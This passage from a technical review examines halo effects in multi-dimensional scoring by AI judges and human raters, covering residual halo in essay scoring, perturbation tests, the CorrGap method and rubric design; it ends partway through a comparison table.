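If the rows are models, 0.93 is much less impressive. The set had only twelve models, ranging from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A model as weak as OPT-125M will rank near the bottom on almost any criterion. Rank correlations over so few models can also stay high when the rankings disagree in detail. For example, if two criteria produce the same ranking except that the first and second models are swapped, the third and fourth are swapped, and so on, every model is one place off, but the rankings still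 correlate at 0.96.

Averaging over 500 prompts hides even more. The study reports a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.90 or higher for correctness, completeness and style. Alpha shows how steadily a set of questions ranks the test-takers, and 0.90 normally counts as excellent. But it rises with the number of questions. With 500 prompts, it reaches 0.90 even if the scores on any two prompts correlate at only 0.018:

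500 × 0.018 / (1 + 499 × 0.018) = 0.90.

The average scores could therefore rank the models very consistently even if a score on one prompt gave almost no information about which model was better. The verdict analysis has to use those noisy single-prompt scores.

If 0.93 does describe single judgements, the unexplained variance is more worrying. Weights hardly matter when the criteria agree that closely, so the variance can't be put down to judges following the prompt and weighting the criteria differently for different tasks, which a formula with one set of weights can't capture. If two criteria correlate at 0.93, a verdict that copied one of them would leave only 1 − 0.93², or 14%, unexplained by the other. The formula left 26% unexplained even for GPT-4o-mini, so the verdicts would also have to depend on something outside the rubric, or on chance. If the criteria agree closely only on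 average, shifting weights could explain more of the gap, and a judge that shifts them sensibly is following the prompt.

Unreadable replies account for less of the unexplained variance. When the software couldn't find a score in a judge's reply, it recorded a tie, which adds noise. This happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores in the two main settings without reasoning. But QwQ-32B's failure rate was 5.2% with one set of models and 0.8% with another, and about 60% of the variance in its verdicts was unexplained in both cases.

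Conciseness was one of the more distinct criteria, which Feuer and colleagues attribute partly to the judges ignoring it in their overall verdicts. That would fit a halo explanation, since a general impression may have less effect on the score for a quality that doesn't contribute to it. A simpler explanation is that the judges may have rated conciseness largely by length, much as people rated verbosity in HelpSteer2, because the prompt said that short answers usually score higher on it. Extra length tends to make an answer more complete and less concise, which separates those two scores whatever the judge thinks of the answer. But a hint about length was not enough to make a criterion distinct. The prompt also said that short answers usually score higher on correctness, and the judges still often confused correctness with completeness and style.

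Each published correlation is between scores from the same judge, so it can't separate a halo effect from a real correlation between the qualities being scored. Comparing scores from different judges would help, and this is possible because all four judges rated the same models' answers.

### Essays scored one at a time

*LLM Judges as Raters*, by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, computes correlations across individual essays and finds lower values. It tested 12 judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen on 2,377 school essays, of which 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam and the rest were in English. Each judge scored every Portuguese essay three times on the exam's five official competencies. The average correlation between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge.

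Much of that reflects real differences between the writers, so Sunkavalli's main measure was residual halo, the correlation that remains after the many-facet Rasch model's adjustments. It averaged 0.264 on the Portuguese essays and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and methods in writing before data collection, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

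The judges read the same essays with the same instructions, so the range in residual halo shows that the choice of judge matters. All six Anthropic models had values between 0.15 and 0.22. Residual halo fell from 0.38 to 0.16 between two generations of Meta's Llama but rose from 0.25 to 0.49 between Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite.

A judge's total scores can agree with human totals about equally well whether its sub-scores are distinct or nearly interchangeable. Claude Sonnet 4 had a residual halo of 0.15 and Nova 2 Lite had 0.49, yet their total scores correlated almost equally with the human totals, at 0.51 and 0.50. A developer who chose between them by their agreement with people would have missed the difference in halo.

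### Do AI judges show more halo than trained people?

The pre-registered hypothesis was that the AI judges' residual halo would exceed that of trained human raters by more than 0.10. The human figures came from two sets of English essays, in which two trained raters had scored each essay on several traits. Residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 for the raters of set 7 and 0.26 for those of set 8, with a pooled value of 0.148. The judges' average was 0.116 above the pooled value, so the difference exceeded the hypothesized threshold by 0.016.

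The comparison was a poor one, because the judges had scored Portuguese essays on five competencies and the people had scored English essays on different traits. Either difference could change how much correlation the statistical model leaves behind. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the people, and put everyone's scores into one model per essay set. The result reversed:

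| Essay set | AI judges, range | AI judges, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The typical judge now showed less halo than either person. Across both sets, only two judges, both in set 8, showed more halo than the person with less, and neither showed more than the other person.

Sunkavalli still calls the question unresolved until someone repeats the matched comparison as a pre-registered study, for two reasons. First, the extra check came after the first result was known and an independent review had pointed out the mismatch. Sunkavalli admits that a clear failure of the hypothesis might not have prompted a second look. Second, the human raters' residual halo rose sharply when the AI judges were added to the calculation, although the human raters' scores had not changed.

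The second comparison may also be biased in the judges' favour. The model includes 11 judges and two people, so its estimate of an essay's quality is mostly the judges' collective opinion. If the judges as a group overrate an essay, the model counts much of the excess as quality. A person who marked the essay lower on every trait, perhaps rightly, then seems to have a general dislike of it.

Set 7 provides some evidence of such a group difference. All 11 judges were relatively generous to weak essays and relatively harsh on strong ones, compared with the trained raters. A person who uses more of the scale will score above the model's expectation on every trait of a strong essay and below it on every trait of a weak one, and residual halo counts this pattern as halo. The same problem would affect any rater in a small minority, so a fairer model would include equal numbers of people and judges,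 or estimate quality from raters outside the comparison.

Human marks for the Portuguese essays had a residual halo of 0.48, almost as high as that of the worst AI judge. This doesn't settle the question either, because some of the halo could come from differences in strictness between markers, and the dataset doesn't record who marked which essay.

### What an effective dimension counts

Two statistics in the work of Mukherjee and colleagues on Indian-language answers look like direct counts of separate dimensions. Only one of them is.

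The researchers give an effective dimensionality of about 2.1 for task quality and 2.4 for the more subjective dimensions, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations. They calculated each number from the scores that three people gave to the same answers on one dimension. It is the participation ratio of a table with a row for each answer and a column for each person, so it can't exceed 3. The calculation doesn't use scores from other dimensions or from AI judges.

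The number is in fact little more than a restatement of how well people agree. If every pair of raters correlates at r and their scores vary equally, the participation ratio of three raters is

3 / (1 + 2r²).

The people's average correlation was 0.47 on task quality, which gives 2.1, and about 0.36 on the other two dimensions, which gives 2.4. These match the published values. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and report that, after controlling for agreement between the people, the measure no longer predicts how far judges differ from people. So a value of 2.4 doesn't mean that raters perceived 2.4 qualities in an answer.

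The other statistic, which does compare dimensions, is the number of principal components needed to cover 95% of the variance in a judge's scores. The researchers calculated it from scores for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness on 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. All four components were needed for the human scores, but three or fewer were enough for 11 of the 14 untuned judges.

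If the four columns vary equally and every pair has the same correlation, the count translates like this:

| Correlation between dimensions | Components needed |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 3 |
| 0.90 to 0.93 | 2 |
| Above 0.93 | 1 |

The results suggest that most AI judges' scores overlapped heavily across dimensions and the human scores did not. But a high component count is weak evidence that raters distinguished four qualities, because four columns of random numbers would also need four components. The human scores in this dataset combine ratings from 15 annotators, so they could be quite noisy.

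A low count is ambiguous too. If a judge gives nearly every answer the same clarity score, those scores have almost no variance, and 95% of the total variance can be covered without them. This ceiling effect can lower the count without showing that clarity moves with the other scores. It seems to have been common. In a separate test of 40 judges, including specially trained versions, the researchers could use only 28 for clarity but at least 37 for each of the other dimensions.

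Judges that used more components did not align much better with human scores, either (the correlation across the 40 judges was only 0.12). The extra distinctions a judge makes can be ones that people don't make.

### Rubrics whose scores barely correlate

Some AI judges give scores on different dimensions that hardly move together. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of AI agents write 86 business reports about 43 gaming laptops. Five AI judges scored each report on structure, coherence, conciseness, actionability, root cause analysis and strategic depth. When the scores were averaged across judges, the 15 correlations between dimensions ranged from −0.16 to 0.21, with a mean of 0.03. In a sample of 86, unrelated scores often have correlations as large as 0.2 in either direction, so none of these is clearly different from zero. The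 researchers conclude that the dimensions are "genuinely distinct signals".

The judges agreed poorly, but the resulting noise probably doesn't hide a strong general factor across all six dimensions. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.08 and 0.17 for the writing scores and between 0.22 and 0.30 for the usefulness scores. If we take the lowest figure as the reliability of one judge, the average of five would have a reliability of about 0.30. Correcting for that much noise raises the mean correlation only from 0.03 to 0.10. Noise could still hide a close relationship between one pair of dimensions, such as structure and coherence, which had a correlation of 0.21.

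The similarity of the reports matters more, because it leaves little true covariation between dimensions to find. All the reports covered laptops with the same graphics chip, strong models wrote them to the same instructions, and 85 of the 86 gave every listed specification correctly. Many scores were also near the top of the scale, with 98% of actionability scores at least 4.9 out of 5. Scores near the maximum also explained much of the AI reviewer's near-zero correlations in the study of feedback on student assignments.

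Halo should persist even when texts are similar, however. The ceilings would suppress some of its effect, and the rubric may have suppressed more because its definitions read like checklists. A report gets a 5 for structure if it has all six required sections and flawless formatting, and a 5 for actionability if every recommendation states who should do what, when, and with what impact. Each judge also scored each dimension with a separate prompt, a practice that lowered residual halo in the essay audit.

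The experiment offers better evidence that the dimensions differ. In half the teams, a manager agent could send work back for revision. Reports from those teams averaged 3.98 on conciseness, against 4.18 for the others, but their structure scores were almost the same (4.64 and 4.62). A worse general impression should have lowered both scores, although this is a weak test because the structure scores were close to the maximum. Human ratings don't confirm the difference in conciseness. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports, and they agreed on which was more concise less often than chance would predict.

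Noise and uniform texts are much less likely to explain the low correlations in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o scored 4,210 remarks, averaging about eight words each, that surgeons made to trainees during operations. The six criteria were encouragement, urgency, actionability, timeliness, clarity and reflection. The mean absolute correlation between them was 0.26, and the highest was 0.63, between urgency and actionability.

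Random error can't explain this, because two runs of GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.92 on every criterion. GPT-4o also agreed fairly well with people on a sample of 30 remarks, at 0.54 to 0.79. The remarks varied widely, from "stop that bleeding right there" to "so what does that tell you?"

Those two remarks suggest why the scores don't move together. The first is urgent and the second invites reflection, but that difference doesn't make either one better feedback. Most of the criteria describe what kind of remark it is, not how good it is. As with verbosity in HelpSteer2, a judge who likes a remark has no reason to score it higher on all six criteria.

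The low correlations are also partly a result of how the researchers built the rubric. They had GPT-4o propose criteria in five separate sessions, scored the whole dataset on all the proposals, and merged the criteria whose scores moved together. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4o would handle a rubric written in advance.

The encouragement and reflection scores carry separate information. Trainees were less likely to change what they were doing after remarks that scored high on either one. But they were less likely to reply to encouraging remarks and more likely to reply to reflective ones. If both scores measured the same quantity, they could not predict replies in opposite directions.

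Still, a low average can hide a criterion that the others largely duplicate. Kocielnik and colleagues report a variance inflation factor for each criterion, which measures how well the other five scores predict it. The factor equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the criterion's variance that the other scores explain. GPT-4o's highest value was 2.25, so the other scores explained 56% of the variance in its most predictable criterion. The equivalent figures for Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-Next were 70% and 75%. All three models scored the same remarks with the same rubric, so the extra overlap came from the judges.

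## Does an AI judge's score respond to the dimension it names?

Low correlations between a judge's scores on different dimensions don't guarantee that each score measures the dimension it names. A judge could base coherence on spelling and fluency on length, and the two scores could still have a low correlation. Checking for this requires evidence beyond the judge's own scores. Researchers have used human ratings of the same dimension and edits that change only one quality of a text.

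### Scores that follow the wrong quality

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave an early warning that an AI judge's score may not be specific to the dimension it names. The paper used SummEval, a dataset of news summaries by 17 models. Three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency (whether the source article supports the summary's claims), fluency and relevance. The AI judge was G-Eval, a method that prompts a language model, here GPT-4, for a score on one named dimension. G-Eval's coherence scores had a higher rank correlation with the experts' fluency and relevance scores (Kendall's tau of 0.75 for each) than with their coherence scores (0.65).

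This evidence against the judge is weaker than it looks, because the comparison ranks only 17 models. Tau depends on how many of the 136 pairs of models two rankings put in the same order, and the difference between 0.65 and 0.75 comes to about seven pairs. If the same models tend to be both coherent and fluent, a sound judge could produce a difference of that size by chance.

Even if the judge's coherence scores had tracked coherence more closely than any other dimension, that would not have shown that they respond to coherence alone, because they could still rise whenever the prose is fluent.

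### Changing one quality at a time

A more direct test is to introduce a known defect into a text and see which scores change. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 texts, mostly short ones such as summaries and paraphrases. GPT-4 rewrote each text in 18 ways, each introducing one kind of defect. For a sample of the rewrites, forty annotators judged which of 11 criteria each defect should affect. When the criteria had detailed definitions, the annotators' answers matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

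The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell, on a scale from 1 to 5, after four of the edits:

| Edit | Fluency | Coherence | Grammar | Informativeness | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 2.52 | 3.68 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 3.65 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
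| A missing sentence | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The judge's grammar and coherence scores tracked those qualities poorly. Edits that introduced a false statement, such as one about which tablet brand someone recommended, lowered a text's grammar score by 2.78 points, even though a false statement can be grammatical. Shuffling the sentences should hurt coherence, but it lowered the coherence score by only 0.15 points.

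The first two rows also suggest different kinds of halo. Conflicting facts lowered all the scores by similar amounts, as one would expect if one salient defect or a poor general impression affected every score. Spelling mistakes lowered the fluency score far more than the informativeness score, which looks more like a judge confusing related criteria.

Part of the problem seems to be that the judge makes a default judgment whatever it is asked to rate. When Hu and colleagues removed a criterion's definition or left the criterion blank, GPT-3.5 still reacted strongly to bad grammar and contradictions. More detailed definitions changed its behaviour very little, although they made the scores on different criteria somewhat less alike.

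GPT-4 was better at lowering the scores that should fall but worse at keeping the others unchanged. It may simply have reacted more to every defect.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, explain why a judge should be tested for both *invariance* (its score stays the same after an irrelevant edit) and *sensitivity* (its score changes after a relevant one). Without reading the text, a judge could pass any invariance test by giving every text a 4, or any sensitivity test by changing its score after every edit. Because reacting to everything raises sensitivity, they compare judges at similar levels of invariance.

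In one study, seven AI judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. When set to keep their verdict after about 94.5% of harmless edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They were better at noticing when a claim was edited to cover more cases ("in all basins" for "in this basin") than when it was edited to sound more certain. The study used one criterion, so it doesn't measure halo between dimensions, but it shows that a judge can be stable under harmless edits and still miss most of the changes it is supposed to detect.

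With a rubric, a single edit can test whether a score responds to its own dimension and whether it ignores the others. A spelling mistake, for example, should change the spelling score but not the score for factual accuracy. Chen and colleagues insist that people decide which scores should change, because otherwise the experiment compares one model's judgments with another's. But people can be wrong too. In Hu and colleagues' study, annotators overlooked repetition much as GPT-3.5 did, even though the definition of fluency mentioned it.

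### What an edit can prove

If only a text's spelling changes and its score for factual accuracy falls, the spelling change caused the fall. Repeating the judgement a few times is enough to rule out random variation.

The result is much weaker evidence about how often this happens in practice. The researcher chooses the size of each defect, and modern models may rarely write an answer with a dozen misspellings. A large effect in the experiment could therefore distort far fewer real ratings than a small effect of a common feature, such as length.

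An unchanged score is also hard to interpret. The judge may have correctly ignored the defect, failed to detect it, or detected a decline too small to register on a five-point scale. If the text already had the lowest score, the score couldn't fall further.

Some qualities are hard to change without changing others. Removing the most important fact from a summary makes it less relevant, but it may also leave a gap in the argument, and then a lower coherence score is correct. If annotators decide whether coherence should fall, their own halo effect can bias the answers used to check the judge.

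In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) examined what happens inside the judge, which the previous experiment does not show. They gave two specialised judge models pairs of summaries, one clean and one with an error, and copied parts of the model's internal state from the clean run into the other to see which parts restored the original rating. At first, the models handled different kinds of error differently. Wrong prepositions involved the neighbouring words, while wrong names and numbers involved mainly the changed words. Later, information about all eight kinds of error passed through the same middle layers and ended in one rating. The prompt asked only for one general rating, so the model had to combine the errors somewhere, and the merging does not establish a halo effect. Running the experiment with a separate prompt for each dimension would show whether the errors still merge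 when they should stay separate.

### CorrGap: looking where the dimensions disagree

Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, propose CorrGap, a test for unedited texts. They had noticed judges citing the wrong evidence. For instance, when they asked Llama 3.3 70B to rate a summary's relevance, its explanation was that the summary lacked a clear narrative flow.

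If other qualities influence a judge's score for correctness, the damage should be greatest on answers whose correctness is unlike their other qualities. An answer that is good at everything will get a high correctness score either way. CorrGap compares the judge's accuracy on the two kinds of answer:

1. Take human scores for every answer on every dimension, and convert them to percentiles so that strictly and leniently scored dimensions are comparable.
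2. For each answer, measure the distance between its percentile on the target dimension and its average percentile on the others.
3. Group the answers by their human score on the target dimension. Within each group, put the half with the largest distances in a "far" set and the rest in a "near" set.
4. Correlate the judge's target scores with the human ones in each set. CorrGap is the absolute difference between the two correlations.

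In this invented example, correctness is the target and plain scores replace percentiles. The judge moves each correctness score one point towards the answer's other qualities.

| Answer | Human correctness | Human average on the rest | Set | Judge's correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Near | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 | Far | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | Near | 2 |
| D | 2 | 4 | Far | 3 |
| E | 3 | 3 | Near | 3 |
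| F | 3 | 1 | Far | 2 |
| G | 4 | 4 | Near | 4 |
| H | 4 | 1 | Far | 3 |

In the near set, the judge agrees perfectly with people, so the correlation is 1. In the far set, the human scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge's scores are 2, 3, 2 and 3, so the correlation is 0.45. CorrGap is the difference, 0.55.

Grouping by human score matters because correlations depend on the range of scores. If the far set contained mostly 2s and 3s and the near set mostly 1s and 4s, the correlations would differ even for a perfectly independent judge with some random error. The example avoids this because each set has one answer at every score level.

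### Does the test work?

Li and Chaturvedi first tried CorrGap on FactScore, a method that should have hardly any halo. FactScore splits a summary into small factual statements and calculates the share that the source supports, so fluent prose is unlikely to affect the score. They compared it with Analyze-Rate, a general method in which the judge writes an analysis before giving a score. Both methods scored SummEval summaries for consistency, using three language models. FactScore's gaps were 0.050 to 0.059, none of them statistically significant. Analyze-Rate's were 0.120 to 0.224, and all were significant.

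They also made artificial scores by adding random errors to human scores, then replaced some of those errors with one-point shifts towards the other dimensions, as in the example above. When a third of the scores had such shifts, CorrGap detected them in three of four datasets, but not in the smallest, which has only 140 texts.

The significance test may be a little too lenient. When the errors are purely random, p-values from a correct test should average about 0.50, but the published ones averaged about 0.24 in all four datasets. This could happen if the test counted only the tail of the distribution in which the result fell, which would raise a nominal 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 10%. The difference hardly matters for the strongest results, but it matters for a set-up in which only one of four dimensions is significant.

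### Results for ten models

The main experiment covered news summaries, conversations, stories and summaries of customer reviews. Ten models acted as judges, and seven of them used all three methods: scoring directly, writing an analysis before scoring, and holding a debate between a grader and a critic. For news summaries, each of the 24 combinations of model and method had significant gaps on at least three of the four dimensions. Wherever a gap was significant, the judge was less accurate in the far set, as the halo explanation predicts.

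These are the averages over the four tasks for eight of the models, when they wrote an analysis first:

| Judge | Agreement with people (tau) | CorrGap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.271 | 0.166 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.415 | 0.183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.374 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.404 | 0.161 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.410 | 0.187 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.407 | 0.164 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.372 | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.433 | 0.150 |

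Larger models did not reliably have a smaller gap. The gap was somewhat smaller for the larger Gemma, Qwen and GPT models, but the larger Llama had a bigger gap than the smaller Llama with all three methods.

However, a bigger gap doesn't always mean more halo. A judge that assigned scores at random would have no accuracy to lose in the far set, so its gap would be close to zero. The smallest average gap in the study, 0.119, came from Llama 3.1 8B with the debate method, which also had nearly the lowest agreement with people. The larger Llama's gap may be wider partly because that model had more accuracy to lose. Li and Chaturvedi sensibly recommend reporting CorrGap together with agreement.

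Gaps from different datasets are also hard to compare. Because CorrGap is an absolute difference, chance alone makes it positive, and this effect is larger in small datasets. Llama 3.1 8B's direct scores had an average gap of 0.124 on the 140 review summaries, but the gap was not significant for any dimension. Llama 3.3 70B's direct scores had a smaller average gap of 0.114 on the 1,056 stories, yet the gap was significant for four dimensions.

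The gaps also varied by dimension. On news summaries, they averaged 0.21 for consistency, 0.22 for relevance, 0.32 for coherence and 0.34 for fluency across three judges that wrote an analysis before scoring. Li and Chaturvedi also propose a remedy, DimCheck, which removes irrelevant evidence from the analysis before the judge gives a score.

### Are the human scores a fair standard?

CorrGap treats human scores as the truth, but people show halo too, including the trained essay markers in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Li and Chaturvedi checked whether this could explain their results. They reasoned that halo would affect some annotators more than others and so lower their agreement in the far set, but agreement was similar in the near and far sets.

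This is reassuring only about impressions that the judge doesn't share with the annotators. If it shared their impression, its scores would match theirs, and CorrGap would not detect its halo effect.

In Xiao and colleagues' table of the SummEval expert scores, coherence and relevance had an average tau of 0.67 when both scores came from the same expert, and 0.65 when they came from different experts. So there is almost no sign that an expert's own general impression tied these two dimensions together, at least in how the experts ranked whole models. The 0.65 could mean that the two qualities really go together or that the experts shared a general impression, and we can't tell which from these data.

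Fluency is the weakest part of the standard. Two experts' fluency scores had an average tau of 0.52, while one expert's fluency scores and another's relevance scores had an average tau of 0.57. At this level, one expert's relevance scores predicted another's fluency scores at least as well as the first expert's fluency scores did. Xiao and colleagues found that a statistical model with four separate factors fitted the expert ratings well, so the dimensions aren't identical, but some of the factors were highly correlated.

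Ordinary rating errors can create a gap even when neither the human raters nor the judge shows halo. Suppose people give an answer 2 for correctness and 4 for everything else. The answer may be good apart from its false facts, or the raters may have been too harsh and it deserves a 3 for correctness. Errors like this collect in the far set, because a mistaken correctness score is one reason that score can differ from the others. A judge that correctly gave the answer a 3 would disagree with the human score in the same direction as a judge with halo.

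The effect can be large. The following example assumes that scores are normally distributed, that rating errors on different dimensions are unrelated, and that the human correctness scores correlate at 0.7 with the average of the other dimensions. If the human correctness scores have a reliability of 0.7, a judge that reported the *true* correctness of every answer would have scores that correlate with the human scores at about 0.91 in the near set and 0.76 in the far set. Its CorrGap would be about 0.15, as large as GPT-5.4 mini's. With a reliability of 0.9, the gap would be less than 0.02.

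Comparing annotators' agreement can't rule this out, because three raters can agree closely and all be slightly too harsh. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, how far their average is from the truth doesn't depend on how much they disagree.

The FactScore comparison is a better check on whether errors in the human scores explain Analyze-Rate's gap. FactScore was compared with the same human scores on the same near and far sets, and its gap was much smaller. Unless FactScore was also much less accurate overall, those errors probably explain only a minor part of Analyze-Rate's gap on consistency. But consistency is a favourable case, because the experts agreed on it fairly well, with taus of 0.68 to 0.79. They agreed less on fluency, with taus of 0.40 to 0.63, and fluency has the largest published gap.

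Other qualities therefore probably influence these judges' scores, but CorrGap probably overstates the influence where human ratings are noisy. Splitting the raters into two groups would help. One group's scores could sort the answers into near and far sets, and the other's could serve as the standard. Errors in the standard would then no longer affect which answers end up in the far set.

### Rebuilding the overall score

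A rubric can also fail if the overall score doesn't follow from the separate scores. Bhat and Varma tested this in *What makes the whole?* with four models, three prompts and four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. A combination of the dimension scores explained 75.5% to 93.4% of the variance in the overall scores, more than Feuer and colleagues explained for any judge on Arena-Hard Auto.

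A weighted sum of the dimension scores can reproduce the overall score even if the judge reached an overall judgment first and set the dimension scores to match. In that case, the dimension scores and the overall score all repeat the same impression, and almost any set of weights will reproduce the overall score. The match therefore doesn't show that the judge assessed each dimension and then added them up.

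Bhat and Varma examined the judges' weights and tested how the judges responded when they deliberately made one trait of a text worse. The order of importance implied by the judges' weights was almost unrelated to the order implied by human ratings, with taus from −0.07 to 0.20. Even when a judge's overall score was easy to rebuild from its component scores, the judge did not necessarily respond properly when one trait got worse. This second result is more telling because it doesn't depend on estimating weights.

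Weights are hard to estimate when dimensions are highly correlated. If four dimensions all correlate at 0.9, the standard error of each weight is about 2.75 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated and explained the same share of the variance. Some of the disagreement between human and AI weights could therefore be noise in either set of estimates.

Besides noise, AI judges' choices can reflect stable priorities that differ from judge to judge. *JudgeProfile* (2026) predicted judges' overall choices between two answers from their choices on separate attributes. Each judge's weights were highly reproducible across different halves of its data, with corrected correlations of 0.911 to 0.986, while weights for different judges correlated at only 0.609 on average. Two judges with the same rubric may therefore rank answers differently because they weight its dimensions differently.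 The researchers note that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not how it reaches a verdict.

In Bhat and Varma's experiments, the structure the rubric imposed explained 38.4% of the variance in how judges combined the parts, and the choice of model only 2.2%. The essay audit, however, found large differences in residual halo among judges with identical instructions. The two studies measured different things, and four models are a small sample of the available judges. A developer whose scores look suspicious has reason to try a different rubric as well as a different judge.

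## What makes raters keep the dimensions apart?

Researchers have tried redesigning the form, reordering the questions, training raters, splitting the work among them, and editing an AI judge's reasoning before it gives a score. Most of these changes had small or inconsistent effects. The studies that seemed to show large effects usually measured how alike the scores were rather than how accurate they were.

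### A form with the same levels for everything

In Western Australia's school tests, about 200 trained raters marked stories by some 87,000 children a year. They gave each story nine scores, one for an overall judgement and the rest for qualities such as spelling, vocabulary and text organisation. Seven of the nine scales ran from 0 to 7. *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014) reports that the total scores had three peaks, at about 9, 18 and 27 points, which are the totals for nine 1s, nine 2s and nine 3s. About 55% of the children had the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria. The reading and mathematics scores had no such peaks.

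Humphry and Heldsinger first suspected that the overall judgement was influencing the other scores. To test this, they gave each of 27 raters only one criterion to mark on a set of 632 scripts, so nine people marked each script without seeing one another's scores. The apparent halo persisted.

One rater's liking for a story can't make nine raters' scores match, so individual impressions were probably not the main cause of the agreement. The experiment doesn't rule out an impression that all nine shared, and a rater who scores only one dimension may still judge the story as a whole. Some of the agreement must also come from real differences in the stories' quality.

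A developer who gives each dimension to a different rater may therefore gain less than expected. Splitting the work can also make profiles less reliable, as the strong-halo example showed. Splitting improves the profiles only if raters judge a dimension better when they consider it alone.

Humphry and Heldsinger next looked at the rubric's wording. A story earned a 2 for form if it had a beginning and a complication, and a 2 for text organisation if it had two or more connected ideas. Almost any story that meets the first description also meets the second. They rewrote the descriptions to remove such overlaps and had 20 raters score 300 scripts with the new version, but the apparent halo fell only modestly.

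The remaining possible cause was the grid itself. If a scale has more levels than raters can distinguish, they may repeat a score from another criterion. If it has too few, they can't record differences they see. For the new rubric, the test's English team compared about 100 sample stories and wrote a level for each difference in quality they could describe. Vocabulary got seven levels and paragraphing got three. The humps had appeared in each of the five years before the change and appeared in none of the three years after it.

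The new form clearly changed the totals, but a smooth distribution is weak evidence that raters judged each quality separately. A rater who formed a single impression of each story and gave the matching score on every scale could produce only eight different totals on the old form. On the new form, where the scales have different lengths, the same rater would produce 18 by choosing the nearest point on each scale. The humps in the distribution would largely disappear even if every score still reflected one overall impression.

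Humphry and Heldsinger also report that raters' comments and the patterns of scores suggested finer distinctions with the new rubric. Its results correlated at 0.92 with a ranking from 20 judges who compared stories in pairs, but this supports the overall result, not the separate scores. The paper gives no correlations between criteria for either version of the rubric. The redesign also replaced several criteria, so the number of levels may not explain the whole change.

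HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback both use five levels for every dimension. Since most HelpSteer2 answers get full marks for coherence, raters may see only two or three levels of it. Scales of different lengths would be easy to test, but the test should compare each score with an independent standard, not just check whether the totals look smoother.

### Order, separate sittings and training

In *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing* (2020), Kim tested whether the order of the criteria matters. Eleven newly trained raters in South Korea marked 30 English essays on content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. Each rater marked the essays three times, at least a week apart: once with the criteria in the usual order, once in reverse and once in random order. The software displayed one criterion at a time and didn't let raters go back.

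| Order of criteria | Average correlation between criteria | Average variance of the scores within an essay |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Reverse | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.59 |

A rater with more halo should have higher correlations between criteria and less variance among the scores within an essay. The random order had the lowest correlations, but the usual order had the most variance, and all the differences were small. Kim concludes that random order reduced halo, mainly because a statistical model could then separate the criteria more clearly by difficulty. That index can also mislead, because a rater who always scored organisation one point below vocabulary would separate the two perfectly by difficulty, even though one score added no information to the other.

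The difference was much larger between these raters and four experienced teachers who had marked the same essays earlier. The teachers scored only one criterion per sitting and waited at least a week before the next. Correlations between their scores on different criteria ranged from 0.23 to 0.61 and averaged 0.39. Noise explains little of the gap, because the published reliabilities imply, by the Spearman–Brown formula, that two teachers' scores correlated at about 0.56 and two novices' at about 0.65. But the teachers also had more experience, so we can't tell how much the separate sittings helped. A developer could find out by having the same people score some answers in one sitting and others one criterion per sitting.

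In training, the novices went through the definitions with examples, marked three sample essays and compared their scores with the teachers'. Those with large discrepancies got more practice. The novices' scores still correlated at about 0.76. Kim notes that training tends to change newcomers more than experienced raters, who have settled views about good writing.

The content of the training also matters. Some courses warn raters about errors such as halo. Others, called frame-of-reference training, teach raters a common standard by having them score examples and then explaining the correct scores. In a 1994 review of training for job appraisal, David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt found that each type generally improved what it was designed to improve. A course can therefore reduce halo without making the scores more accurate.

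Training that discourages raters from copying one score into every box, without helping them judge each quality, can make their ratings look more discerning but be less accurate. When qualities are closely related and hard to see, giving them all the same average score can be more accurate than scoring each separately, as the earlier example showed. Training on worked examples is safer because it can help raters judge each quality better.

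### One call or several

AI judges make it easy to separate the dimensions, since a developer can send one request per dimension and the judge keeps no memory of the other scores. Four studies have compared this with asking for all the scores at once, and they seem to disagree:

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result of separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM Judges as Raters* | Correlation left between a judge's scores after removing essay quality | Median fell from 0.31 to 0.16 |
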